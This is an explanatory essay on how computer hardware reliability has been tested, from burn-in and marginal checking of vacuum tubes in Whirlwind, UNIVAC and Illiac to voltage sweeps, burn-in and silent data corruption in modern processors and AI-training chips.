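Suppose that 20 tubes in every 1,000 have a bad weld and fail after 100 hours on average, while the other 980 fail at 1 per cent per 1,000 hours. If each kind has a constant hazard rate, the group initially fails at 21 per cent per 1,000 hours. After 100 hours only about seven of the badly welded tubes are left, and the rate is 8.5 per cent. After 500 hours almost none remain, and the rate has fallen to 1.1 per cent even though no individual tube has become more reliable.

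Some tube types did not follow this pattern. Whirlwind's 7AK7s tended to fail early, but its 7AD7s mostly wore out later. IBM's engineers found that heater-cathode faults in the 5687 became increasingly common after 4,000 hours. A burn-in of 100 or even 500 hours would have missed nearly all of these later failures.

### How much does a trial run help?

A formula named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull makes it possible to calculate the benefit. The fraction of parts that survive to age *t* is

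S(t) = exp(−(t/scale)^shape).

The scale is a number of hours, and it sets how long the parts last: by that age about 63 per cent have failed, whatever the shape. The shape sets how the hazard rate changes with age. The hazard rate is

h(t) = (shape/scale) × (t/scale)^(shape − 1),

which falls with age if the shape is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1 and rises if it is above 1.

Among parts that have survived a burn-in of *b* hours, the fraction that gets through another *t* hours is S(b + t)/S(b). With a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 1,000,000 hours, about 3.1 per cent of new parts fail in their first 1,000 hours. Of parts that have survived a 100-hour burn-in, only about 2.3 per cent fail in their next 1,000 hours. With other shapes the benefit disappears, as these examples show:

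| Length of burn-in | Shape 0.5, scale 1,000,000 h | Shape 1, scale 100,000 h | Shape 2, scale 10,000 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 hours | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 hours | 1.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Each percentage is the share of installed parts that fail in their first 1,000 hours of service. With shape 1, a part that has run for 1,000 hours is exactly as reliable as a new one, so burn-in achieves nothing. With shape 2, burn-in only uses up part of the component's life. Burn-in therefore helps only while the hazard rate is falling.

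Even then, burn-in uses up more tubes than it saves. Engineers would have to start with about 5,050 tubes to fill a 5,000-tube machine with survivors of the 100-hour burn-in in the first column, because about 50 would fail on the test rack. About 114 of the installed tubes would then fail in the machine's first 1,000 hours, instead of 156 without burn-in. Losing 50 tubes to prevent 42 failures makes sense only because a failure on the test rack doesn't interrupt the computer's work.

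A single Weibull curve cannot describe a tube's whole life, because with a shape parameter below 1 the failure rate falls forever, and real tubes eventually wear out. The practical question was how long burn-in should last. Eleanor McElwee's *Statistical Evaluation of Life Expectancy of Vacuum Tubes Designed for Long-Life Operation* (1951) provides some evidence. McElwee worked at the tube manufacturer Sylvania and had life-test records for several groups of subminiature tubes, some of them run for 5,000 hours. After the first 500 hours, the failure rate was fairly constant, at about half its earlier level. A 500-hour burn-in would therefore have roughly halved the failure rate of such tubes in service, but it would have required running every tube continuously for three weeks. A longer burn-in would have reduced the rate little further.

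For contrast, McElwee cited fluorescent lamps with an average life of 7,500 hours, of which no more than 2.5 per cent would fail before 5,500 hours. Burning in those lamps would have revealed almost no early failures.

### UNIVAC

UNIVAC was a commercial computer from the company that ENIAC's designers had founded. Eckert, Weiner and colleagues (1951), in *The UNIVAC system*, reported that weak tubes and faulty solder joints had gone undetected when the first machine was installed. The tubes were "bothersome" at first. After about eight months, an average of two tubes a week stopped the machine during computation, or one every 68 hours in a scheduled week of 136 hours. Most of the weak tubes had presumably failed by then, while the customer was using the machine, though the engineers were also correcting design faults during those months.

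The company then tried to deal with weak tubes before they reached the customer. In *The UNIVAC Tube Program*, Hinkelman and Kraus (1953) described a programme that began with circuit design and tube selection, continued with processing before installation and ended with marginal checks in service. They judged it a success based on the performance of four UNIVACs, the first of which had run for 16,000 hours, or nearly two years of continuous operation. Because the machines' performance reflected the whole programme, it doesn't show whether the processing before installation, or any other single measure, was responsible.

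The US Air Force, which had the second UNIVAC, bought its spare tubes on the open market and tested them itself. Robert Kopp, speaking for its engineers at the December 1953 conference, said they had replaced roughly 2,100 tubes in about 18 months to cure failures and had rejected another 1,300 before use. If all the replacements came from the tested stock, the engineers rejected nearly two in five of the tubes they tested, whereas ENIAC's technicians had rejected about one in twenty. The suppliers may account for some of the difference. Tubes from one manufacturer became gassy, and those from another lost most of their emission after 2,000 hours, a fault that no short test would have revealed.

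Kopp's group also learned that a cold tube could pass a test for shorts and then fail it at the temperature inside the computer. They concluded that they needed a bench that could preheat many tubes at once.

A staff shortage led to a more drastic test. The Air Force had never deliberately switched off its UNIVAC until the first weekend of September 1953, when it cut the machine's schedule from seven days a week to five. The following week, the machine did exactly eight hours of good work. Tubes that had been barely adequate were no longer adequate after cooling, and the engineers removed bad tubes "by the score". After each later weekend, they turned out the room lights and looked for tubes that were not glowing. They found fewer each time, and by about the sixth week the machine started work without delay.

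The decline in losses suggests that the machine contained a limited number of vulnerable tubes and that the first few weekend shutdowns removed most of them. If each shutdown had damaged sound tubes at a steady rate, the losses would have continued. The computer had been running for over a year by then, so many of the vulnerable tubes had probably run for much longer than any burn-in. But they had run at a steady temperature, which does not test whether a tube can withstand cooling down, and a burn-in removes only the tubes whose defects appear under its own conditions.

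### Inspection and selection

IBM relied heavily on inspecting the inside of new tubes for flaking cathode coatings, weld particles, broken mica supports and poor glass. Goetz and Geisler acknowledged that a tube with one of these flaws might pass every electrical test at first, but they considered it a hazard in a machine with thousands of tubes. IBM also ran random samples from production lots for 500 hours and accepted a lot only if 90 per cent of the readings on leakage, emission and stability were still within limits. The sampling protected customers from bad batches, but it could miss an isolated defective tube.

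The University of Illinois had to be less strict with Illiac, whose memory stored digits as spots of charge on the screens of 40 cathode-ray tubes. According to J. M. Wier's paper at the same conference, the engineers tested 160 ordinary tubes and rejected about half, because the screen had more than two places that would not hold a charge or because using one spot disturbed its neighbours too much. They could not find a complete set without flaws among the tubes they kept, so they used small magnets to steer the beam away from the bad places.

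In the following eleven months the engineers replaced 43 storage tubes, 16 of them because of flaws. Flaws also caused 81 of the 179 errors that Wier attributed to the memory. These errors occurred when parts in the beam-aiming circuit drifted and the beam landed on a flaw. The selection test had measured the tubes under one set of conditions, and defects that were harmless under those conditions caused errors when another part of the machine changed.

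### Could a harsher test save time?

A manufacturer that promised 5,000 hours of tube life could not run every batch for seven months before selling it. Sylvania's engineers therefore looked for a test exactly ten times as severe as normal use, so that 500 hours of testing would equal 5,000 hours of service. They tried changing the voltage, current and power on subminiature tubes with indirectly heated cathodes.

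The attempt failed because, McElwee reported, the tests could not speed up normal failures without introducing influences absent from normal operation. In particular, loss of emission in the accelerated tests did not correlate satisfactorily with loss in ordinary use. A likely reason is that a cathode deteriorates through several chemical and physical processes, and extra heat or current does not speed them all up equally. A tube that does well in the accelerated tests may therefore resist a different process from the one that would make it fail in ordinary use.

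Harsh tests did work for some single faults. Sylvania's engineers found that switching heaters on and off tested their quality, that immersion revealed air leaks, and that a fatigue test exposed shorts and poor welds. Whirlwind's tapping test similarly looked for intermittent shorts, since a tap only has to move a loose particle that is already in the tube. The engineers had good reason to want such a test. In February 1952, L. O. Leighton wrote in the project's *Bi-Weekly Report* (1952) that the computer had suffered an unusually large number of intermittent failures in two weeks, many of them in tubes. He called for components to be made and assembled more carefully, and the project had already ordered an improved version of the worst tube type.

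IBM used a similar device on tubes returned by customers. The device rotated each tube and struck it ten times with a force of about 50 times gravity. It could detect a fault lasting a millionth of a second, but Geisler said such brief faults were very rare and most faults lasted between a tenth of a millisecond and a few milliseconds. This agrees with what the Whirlwind test shop had found.

For the gradual loss of emission, Sylvania went back to running tubes normally and used statistics to save time. McElwee measured a sample's average life as the hours its tubes had actually served, as a percentage of the hours they would have served without any failures. The figure *y* followed the curve

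y = 99 × b^x,

where *x* is the age in thousands of hours and *b* depends on the quality of the tubes. For *y* to be at least 80 per cent at 5,000 hours, *b* must be at least 0.958, which means that *y* must be at least 96.9 per cent at 500 hours. A sample of five tubes can therefore lose only about 78 of its 2,500 tube-hours. One tube that fails before about 420 hours is enough to reject the lot.

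McElwee checked this limit against more than 130 five-tube samples that had passed it. All of them met the 80 per cent requirement at 5,000 hours, and their average was 89.4 per cent. The check left out samples that had failed, so it could not measure how many good lots the limit would reject. McElwee warned that the data came from one type of tube made at one Sylvania laboratory, and that the plan suited only conservatively rated long-life tubes from carefully controlled production.

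IBM had not found a good accelerated test by the end of 1953 either. Goetz and Geisler complained that the available procedures were inadequate, so engineers had little data on how tubes would behave at 10,000 hours. In 1960, Tomer still cautioned that passing a vibration test did not guarantee that a tube would survive vibration in its intended equipment, unless the test conditions were identical to those in the field.

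## How many failures did the tests prevent, and which did they miss?

The boldest claim for marginal checking came from MIT, where Taylor (1950) reported in *Marginal Checking as an Aid to Computer Reliability* that half an hour of checking a day had improved the reliability of a 400-tube prototype by a factor of 50. Four years later, the Whirlwind staff began a 20-week count of every failure in the full machine. From their figures, all scheduled maintenance, including marginal checking, appears to have cut interruptions by at most a factor of three.

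### The 50-to-1 result

Taylor's abstract gives the ratio but not the two numbers behind it. The prototype was very probably the five-digit multiplier, which had about 380 tubes. Staff checked its margins for half an hour each working day. It multiplied 31 by 31 about 15,000 times a second, while other circuits checked each product and counted the errors. In the first quarter of 1950 it made seven errors, or about one in 17 billion multiplications, and it ran for 45 days without any (MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory). If Taylor compared a quarter like this with a time before marginal checking began, the multiplier must have been making about 350 errors a quarter, or four a day, at that earlier time.

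That is believable for a new machine, but new machines improve for many reasons, including the correction of design faults. To isolate the effect of checking, the engineers would have needed a second, unchecked multiplier or a period when they left the first one unchecked, and the laboratory's report for that quarter describes neither.

The multiplier's error rate could also change greatly for other reasons. By September 1952 it was making two or three errors a day, about thirty times the rate of early 1950, and all of them came after working hours. The engineers attached a chart recorder to one of the error counters and found two errors at 7.45 one morning. They suspected that somebody was switching equipment on or off in the building, and they replaced no parts (*Bi-Weekly Report*, 26 September 1952). A few months earlier they had attributed a weekend of intermittent errors to swings in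 the mains voltage that the heater regulator could not handle (*Bi-Weekly Report*, 6 June 1952). When the error rate varies this much, a ratio of 50 to 1 could depend heavily on which weeks Taylor compared.

The multiplier was also an easy case because it only ever multiplied 31 by 31, so its test and its work were the same calculation. Wilkes's worry that test programs could never try all the combinations met in real work hardly applied to it.

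In that quarter of 1950, the staff used marginal checking to find all 19 tubes and 28 crystal diodes that they replaced. This does not show that the checks caught every bad part, because the staff could not explain any of the seven errors. They looked for a pattern in when the errors occurred and for a link with the marginal-checking data, and found neither.

### Twenty weeks of failures

Whirlwind itself provides better evidence. Edwin Rich's *Analysis of Recent Performance Records for the Whirlwind Computer System* (1955) covers the period from 28 September 1954 to 10 February 1955. By then the system had about 12,700 tubes, and about 40 per cent of the equipment consisted of terminals for the Cape Cod System, an experimental air-defence network.

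Rich counted 244 incidents in about 2,675 hours of operation. Of these, 189 led to lost working time. The other 55 happened in equipment that nobody needed at the time, but they would have interrupted a full-scale air-defence operation, so he gave them equal weight. He left out failures in new equipment until the engineers had debugged it and worked out how to maintain it. On this basis, the system ran for an average of 10.6 hours between incidents, lost an average of 22.8 minutes to each and was usable for 96.5 per cent of its operating time. In 1951, when Whirlwind had 5,000 tubes, Everett had expected a good machine to run for 5 to 10 hours between random failures.

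Rich's estimate of lost time excludes four unusually long stoppages. The longest, an air-conditioning failure at a weekend when few service staff were available, lasted 12.5 hours. Including them would reduce the usable time only to about 96 per cent, and the operators' reports gave 96.2 per cent for the hours assigned to programmers.

The incidents fell into eight categories:

| Category | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of lost time | Average minutes lost |
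|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tubes | 27 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 29.8 |
| Power-supply tubes | 8 | 3.3% | 8.5% | 59.0 |
| Wiring and connectors | 7 | 2.9% | 4.6% | 36.7 |
| Other components | 16 | 6.6% | 12.5% | 43.6 |
| Blown fuses | 33 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 14.3 |
| Computer alarms | 91 | 37.3% | 11.8% | 7.2 |
| Design weaknesses | 16 | 6.6% | 21.0% | 73.0 |
| Miscellaneous | 46 | 18.8% | 18.6% | 22.5 |

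Alarms and blown fuses are symptoms, and the staff used these two categories when they could not immediately tell the cause. After an alarm they photographed the indicator lights, noted which program was running and restarted the machine, so the average alarm interrupted work for only seven minutes.

During the 20 weeks the staff replaced 437 tubes, not counting those damaged by accident. Only 35 of them had interrupted work or could have done so, and Rich concluded that scheduled maintenance had found the other 402, or about 92 per cent. The staff replaced a tube every 6 hours, but could trace an incident to a particular tube only every 76 hours. Of the 101 other components they replaced, 16 had caused incidents, so maintenance had found the other 85, or about 84 per cent.

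These figures put an upper limit on what maintenance prevented. If each of the 402 tubes and 85 other components found in maintenance would otherwise have caused a separate incident, the system would have had 731 incidents instead of 244, or one every 3.7 hours instead of every 10.6. Maintenance therefore gave at most a threefold improvement overall. For identified tube failures alone, the improvement was at most twelvefold, still well short of 50 to 1.

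The real benefit was probably smaller, because some of the replaced parts would have kept working. In the first quarter of 1950 the engineers replaced 84 of Whirlwind's crystal diodes. The MIT Servomechanisms Laboratory attributed this large number to more marginal checking and a drive to widen every margin, and saw no evidence that crystals deteriorated with age. Circuits that needed great precision also used up tubes quickly. In December 1951 Taylor told the American Institute of Electrical Engineers conference that tube replacements were about 15 per cent per 1,000 hours in the circuits that aimed the memory's electron beams, compared with 2 per cent in the control section. A tube no longer good enough for the beam-aiming circuits might have worked for years in the control section.

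Marginal checking also can't be credited with finding all 402 tubes, because Rich counted everything that scheduled maintenance found, by whatever method. Whirlwind's usable time rose from about 90 per cent of scheduled time in the year to March 1953, according to Daggett and Rich, to 93 per cent of assigned time in early 1954, according to the MIT Digital Computer Laboratory's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 37* (1954). This rise doesn't show how much marginal checking helped, because the staff checked margins throughout and had replaced the troublesome storage tubes with a magnetic-core memory in the meantime. Daggett and Rich wrote that marginal checking "vastly reduces the machine failure rate", but admitted that it was difficult to measure how well their maintenance worked while new equipment kept arriving.

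### How firm is the 92 per cent?

The 35 tube incidents include only those in which the staff could identify the tube. Rich thought tubes had caused many more. Because tubes had the highest failure rate of any component, he assumed that they caused about 85 per cent of the 124 alarms and blown fuses. That adds about 105 incidents and brings the total for tubes to 140, which is close to 60 per cent of all incidents but about 40 per cent of the lost time, because alarms were short. On this assumption, a tube interrupted work, or could have, every 19 hours instead of every 76.

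The 85 per cent figure is a reasonable assumption. In July 1952, for example, a blown fuse stopped the five-digit multiplier, and the staff traced the fault to two tubes that shorted when tapped (*Bi-Weekly Report*, 18 July 1952).

How far the 92 per cent falls depends on what became of the tubes behind the extra 105 incidents:

| Assumption about the 105 incidents | Tubes found before they caused trouble |
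|---|---|
| Tubes caused none of them | 402 of 437 (92%) |
| Each came from a different tube, which the staff later replaced in maintenance | 297 of 437 (68%) |
| Each faulty tube caused five of them before the staff replaced it in maintenance | 381 of 437 (87%) |
| Each came from a different tube, which the staff never replaced | 402 of 542 (74%) |

The last case is the least likely, since an intermittent tube left in its socket would probably have kept causing alarms until somebody found it. If the staff eventually found most of these tubes, the share caught in time is between 68 and 92 per cent, depending on how many alarms a typical bad tube caused.

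The tube-life records from 1952 are a reason to prefer the lower part of that range. Even among 7AD7s, which mostly failed by wearing out, about a third of the failures were mechanical. If the mixture was similar in 1954, voltage excursions would normally have missed about a third of the tube failures. Staff would have found some of these by tapping tubes during maintenance. But maintenance probably could not have caught 92 per cent of failing tubes before they did harm, unless many of the mechanical faults happened to appear first during a test.

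### Faults that gave no warning

In 1952 the Whirlwind engineers tried to measure how many tube failures marginal checking could have found. S. H. Dodd reported that they were dividing all the failures of three tube types, the 7AK7, 3E29 and 715, into two groups (*Bi-Weekly Report*, 6 June 1952). One group was for failures that marginal checking could have found in a machine of final design running around the clock, and the other was for sudden or intermittent failures that it could not have predicted. Dodd described the analysis as nearly complete, but its outcome remains unknown.

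The recorded causes of failure allow a rough estimate for one of the three tube types, the 7AK7. Because 7AK7s mostly broke instead of weakening, marginal checking could probably have predicted fewer than a third of their failures. The estimate is rough because a weld may weaken gradually before it breaks, and a tube's current may drop overnight. Marginal checking was least able to predict failures in the 7AK7, which was also the most reliable of the main types.

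Sudden failures were manageable because engineers could study the fault if a tube shorted and stayed shorted. Daggett and Rich ranked complete failures as the easiest to locate. They described a control that repeatedly ran a program at full speed, stopped it after a chosen number of instructions and restarted it. By moving the stopping point, an operator could see from the indicator lights where a number had failed to pass from one register to another, and then trace the signal with an oscilloscope.

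Intermittent failures were the worst because the evidence disappeared. In the two weeks to 5 June 1952, the operators logged 48 intermittent errors, 15 transient ones and only 9 steady ones, although a single loose contact could have produced many of the 48. The engineers collected photographs of the control panels and reports from users, guessed which part of the machine was responsible, and tapped the tubes there while a test program ran. The program made a steady sound, and a break in it meant that the tap had caused an error. Daggett and Rich called for "a more powerful attack" on intermittent failures, but they thought marginal checking had virtually eliminated those caused by deteriorating parts, leaving mainly bad connections and momentary shorts.

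Some intermittent errors came from circuits that marginal checking could have tested. One night in July 1952, the five-digit multiplier began to make errors because the bias, a steady voltage on the grid, was too low in one amplifier. Small unwanted pulses grew large enough to switch a flip-flop occasionally. The staff fixed the problem by turning an adjustment screw. Marginal checking had not led them to replace anything during that two-week period.

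Daggett and Rich described a similar case in Whirlwind. Occasionally, a stray pulse wrote something back into a register just after it was cleared, so the register seemed to have kept its old contents. The pulse was an echo from a delay line, a component that briefly holds back a signal, whose far end had the wrong termination. The termination had been wrong for some time without causing errors. Then someone did a routine replacement of the amplifier that fed the line, and the new one's slightly stronger output sometimes made the echo large enough to write to the register. Checking that amplifier's margin would have exposed the fault at once. Installing a stronger part had made the circuit less reliable, which is a reason to test after every repair as well as on a schedule.

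### Weak designs

Design weaknesses caused only 16 of Rich's 244 incidents but more than a fifth of the lost time. They took 73 minutes each to fix, over three times the average for all incidents. Rich reported that in several cases marginal checking or the other preventive facilities had been "inadequate", so nobody had noticed the trouble developing and the engineers had to find it by tracing signals.

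Rich estimated how long stoppages would have lasted if engineers had already improved the few sections responsible for much of the lost time. He went through the incidents one by one and reduced the time lost where an improvement would have helped. In his estimate, the average stoppage fell from 22.8 to 16.8 minutes, and the average for those caused by design weaknesses fell from 73 to about 42. He kept the number of incidents the same, although better designs should also have prevented some. He offered the result as a guide for new machines rather than as a case for rebuilding Whirlwind.

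Bench tests could miss a design's weaknesses, as the engineers had learned when the electronic switch passed them and then failed within a week. Daggett and Rich attributed such surprises to the limited range of signals that a test bench could produce and detect. Marginal checking revealed the switch's weakness only after the engineers had installed it, too late to prevent the first failures.

The test can also miss a weak circuit when the system is large. N. D. Wheeler (1957), in *Marginal Inspection of Current Switching Mode Transistor Circuits*, an internal IBM memo, worked through an example for a planned transistor computer. A signal has 200 billionths of a second to pass through ten circuits in a row. The designers allow 20 billionths for each circuit at its slowest, but healthy circuits are about twice as fast, so a chain with one slow circuit takes only about 100. Raising the test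 voltage slows every circuit, but the nine healthy ones are fast enough that the signal still arrives on time, and the test measures only the total delay. Wheeler expected the test to reveal a weak circuit in a long chain only when that circuit stopped switching altogether, whereas in a short chain the signal would arrive late before then. The example was hypothetical and concerned transistors, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the type of component.

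### Fewer failures, or failures at a better time?

Wheeler also wrote that "Marginal Inspection" does not reduce the number of failures observed in a system. It only groups them into a narrow period that the maintenance engineer controls. A worn part fails during the test instead of during later use, and must be replaced either way. He still considered the method entirely practical for making a computer more reliable, because he defined reliability as the probability of running without error for a specified period.

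Whirlwind's figures mostly support his claim. The staff replaced a tube every six hours, and the checks did not make tubes last longer. The checks probably increased the number of replacements, because they rejected parts that still worked.

The saving in hours was modest as well. If each of the 402 tubes found in maintenance had instead caused an average computer-tube stoppage of 29.8 minutes, the system would have lost another 200 hours. The 85 other components, at 43.6 minutes each, would have added 62 hours. Preventive maintenance took about 1.25 hours a day for most of the period and longer at the start, or at least 170 hours in all. If a third of the replaced parts would have lasted beyond the 20 weeks, the hours saved and the hours spent on maintenance were nearly equal. The staff mainly gained a choice of when to stop. A planned repair does not ruin a calculation halfway through,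 and in an air-defence system it need not happen while aircraft are approaching.

Wheeler's rule does not cover a weak design, because correcting the design removes all the failures it would have caused. *Rudiments of Good Circuit Design* (Taylor, 1953) treats correcting weak designs as a second purpose of marginal checking. Taylor complained that circuit designers were decades behind bridge designers, who routinely allowed safety factors of 100 to 200 per cent. He proposed that circuit designers change the value of one component at a time, vary a supply voltage until the circuit failed, and plot the results. The failure points form a boundary around the normal operating point, and the designer can see how close the boundary comes and on which side.

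Taylor used this method to compare two flip-flops that did the same job in the computer. The older one used two pentodes and precision resistors. The newer one used four triodes and several extra diodes, and its designer had been told to avoid precision parts. In the resistor study, the area inside the newer circuit's boundary was about eight times as large, and each component could vary about twice as far. At normal voltage, the older circuit failed when the currents of its two tubes differed by 30 per cent. Taylor could not find tubes unequal enough to make the newer circuit fail, so he estimated its limit at about 70 per cent.

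## How do modern chips drift, and how are they tested?

The billions of transistors in a modern processor have no hot cathodes, but they still drift, and engineers still test processors by varying the supply voltage. A transistor is a tiny silicon switch. Its gate, an electrode on top of a very thin insulating layer, controls the current in the channel of silicon underneath. The gate voltage at which the channel begins to conduct is called the threshold voltage, and it plays much the same role as the cutoff voltage in a tube.

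### How a transistor ages

One major cause of drift is bias temperature instability. While a transistor is under voltage, the electric field across its insulating layer creates defects that trap charge, which raises the threshold voltage and impedes the current, so the transistor switches more slowly. Heat, high voltage and a high duty cycle (a large share of time under stress) speed up the damage, according to *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). A transistor that holds the same digit for hours can therefore age faster than those around it, much as tubes left at cutoff grew the thickest interface layers. Part of the damage reverses once the gate voltage is off, according to *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023), so a chip may perform better in a test after a rest than it does under load.

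Hot-carrier injection has similar symptoms, but the damage does not heal. Whenever a transistor switches, some of the charges crossing its channel gain enough energy to damage it, so wear increases with switching frequency. Wires also age through electromigration, in which a dense current pushes metal atoms along a wire. The wire can thin until its resistance rises or it breaks. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025), a survey of chip-design methods, adds that the circuits distributing the clock signal age unevenly, so the same clock tick can reach different parts of a chip at different times.

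Slower switching causes no errors at first. On each tick of the clock, flip-flops store the signals that have reached them through the logic gates. If a signal arrives after the tick, the flip-flop stores the wrong value. When designers choose the clock speed, they therefore add a guard band, an allowance for ageing, to the delay of the slowest path, which keeps the circuit's answers right as long as the slowdown stays within that allowance.

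### Voltage and frequency sweeps

Lowering the voltage uses up the guard band early. A common approximation makes a circuit's delay proportional to

V / (V − V_t)^1.3,

where V is the supply voltage and V_t the threshold. Suppose that a path takes 1 nanosecond at 0.75 volts when new, that the clock allows it 1.25 nanoseconds, and that ageing raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.33 volts. The delays are then:

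| Supply voltage | New circuit | Aged circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 V (normal) | 1.00 ns | 1.09 ns |
| 0.65 V | 1.20 ns | 1.35 ns |

Both circuits work at the normal 0.75 volts, but only the new one works at 0.65 volts. This is marginal checking with an excursion of 13 per cent. Speeding up the clock to a period of 1.05 nanoseconds at 0.75 volts would also make only the older circuit fail. Test engineers vary voltage and frequency together and plot where the chip passes and fails. The result, called a shmoo plot, is close to the diagram that Taylor recommended to circuit designers in 1953.

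The idea of a marginal part has also survived. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's data centres, quotes a definition of a marginal chip as one that fails at some combination of voltage, temperature and frequency within its specified range but works at others. Finding that combination can take too long. Testing all 500 combinations of ten voltages, ten frequencies and five temperatures for one minute each would take over eight hours, and manufacturers often consider more than several minutes per chip impractical.

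Test inputs are hard to choose because the slowest path through a chip can change with the voltage. Inputs that exercise the slowest path at 0.75 volts may miss it at 0.65 volts. Engineers also still face Jones's problem of where to set the limit, since aggressive test conditions can make sound chips fail.

A chip can also detect late signals while it runs. In 2003 researchers at the University of Michigan presented Razor, a design that adds a second storage element to flip-flops on critical paths. The second element samples the same signal slightly later, and if the two samples differ, the signal was late. The processor then restores the later, correct value and continues. Whirlwind's transfer alarm also compared two copies of a number, but Razor was designed mainly to save power. Because Razor corrected these errors, the processor could run at a lower voltage, without the full guard band.

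### Burn-in with heat and voltage

Chip makers run burn-in at raised temperature and voltage to make early defects appear sooner. For a process that heat accelerates, they usually estimate the gain with the Arrhenius formula,

speed-up = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where the temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and E, the activation energy, describes how strongly the process depends on heat. For a chip that normally runs at 55°C, 48 hours at 125°C are worth about 155 days of use if E is 0.7 electronvolts. If E is 0.3, they are worth only 13 days. One burn-in thus ages some defects by five months and others by two weeks, which is the difficulty that defeated Sylvania's search for a single accelerated tube test.

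Google sends fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips back to the vendors for analysis. Of those returned, 29 per cent failed tests that they had passed when new. Mitra and colleagues attribute these failures to defects that worsened in service, despite burn-in, and much earlier than normal ageing would explain. Google chose which chips to return, so the percentage may not hold for all its defective chips.

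### Wrong answers without an alarm

A defective chip may crash its machine, which reveals the fault. It may also produce a wrong result while the program keeps running, which is called silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper from Google, described processor cores that had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally miscalculated, and called them "mercurial". Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. The same year, Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

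Alibaba tested more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 361 per million corrupted data, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Rates for different processor designs ranged from 8 to 929 per million and were no lower for newer designs.

Newer estimates are higher than Alibaba's. Mitra and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 chips per million have silent faults, out of about 5,000 per million that escape manufacturing tests and fail in some way. The industry expects 100 to 500 escapes per million. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices. Better tests find more faults, so the increase since Alibaba's study does not prove that chips have become worse.

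In six of the 27 faulty processors that Alibaba studied closely, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One processor idled at about 45°C and failed a particular test only above 59°C, which was within its normal range. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another had a core that miscalculated only while neighbouring cores were busy, because they warmed it. In a third case, errors became rarer after an update made the test software more efficient, because the chip ran cooler, so a test can become less effective at finding faults even if its calculations stay the same.

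### What tests in service find

Data-centre operators now do something like Whirlwind's daily checks. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of service for maintenance, and its Ripple system runs tests lasting a fraction of a second alongside normal work. Meta (2022) reported that Ripple could find 70 per cent of the known faults within 15 days, while Fleetscanner took about six months to find the same faults. Only Fleetscanner found another 23 per cent, and only Ripple found the remaining 7 per cent. By 2025 Fleetscanner was testing the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

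Those percentages leave out faults that neither system found. For one widely used type of server at Google, Mitra and colleagues also counted defective machines that came to light in other ways:

| How Google found the defect | Machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any work | 479 | 12% |
| Later tests, during idle time or maintenance | 1,099 | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 1,886 | 49% |
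| Checks inside users' software | 393 | 10% |

Tests found 41 per cent. The rest had already caused some visible trouble, such as a crash or failed check, although that does not mean the machine had corrupted anyone's data. Under one rule, engineers suspected a core if it accounted for at least 80 per cent of a machine's operating-system crashes and the crashes occurred in several different functions, because a software bug would tend to crash the same function on many cores. More than 70 per cent of these suspect cores turned out to corrupt data. Meta's Hardware Sentinel, which also looks for errors concentrated on particular cores, outperforms the company's test-based methods by 41 per cent.

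At Alibaba, 90 per cent of faulty processors failed a test before entering production, a much larger share than at Google. Part of the difference is that Alibaba's total includes only processors that failed some test, much as Rich's 92 per cent for Whirlwind left out failures that he could not trace to a tube. If Google had counted that way, its tests before deployment would have found 30 per cent. The cause of the remaining wide gap is unclear. Alibaba found 64 per cent of its faulty processors in the last round of tests before production, after installing a new system on each machine.

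Choosing tests better could help. In one part of Alibaba's fleet, with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found a fault. Wang and colleagues proposed giving more time to the programs that had found faults.

### Faulty chips in AI training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so even rare faults matter. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed "production margin stress tests". The provider's tests included a short training run with known results, a modern version of Jones's test calculation. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that made every healthy machine give exactly the same numbers, so any difference was due to the fault.

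On the worst machine, nearly 3 per cent of the values from one type of calculation were wrong, while several others made fewer than one error in a billion values, or none. The faults had little effect on the gradient, the set of numbers the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. The error was at most 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size. During training from scratch, the models' average error on the training text was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, but their weights gradually diverged.

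Different weights did not necessarily make a worse model. When the researchers trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines changed its answers no more than shuffling the training examples would have. On one machine, however, the training error jumped near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question in that test wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91 per cent right. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

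ByteDance's experience suggests that a single test before service is not enough. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 faulty graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Burn-in had caught a quarter of the faults, but 40 per cent appeared only around a year after installation. The vendor suspected that heavy use had gradually changed the resistance of some circuits. The sample is small, and faults may have begun long before anyone noticed them. Still, error rates usually rose once a chip had started to miscalculate, which fits gradual deterioration.

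Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective processors. Some failed only on certain operations or ranges of input values, as Wilkes would have expected from his experience with EDSAC. Zheng and colleagues had more success replaying the exact training job that had gone wrong, with the same data, and comparing the results with those of healthy chips. Detailed monitoring could hide the fault because it changed the timing of the work, and on two processors it lowered the error rate.

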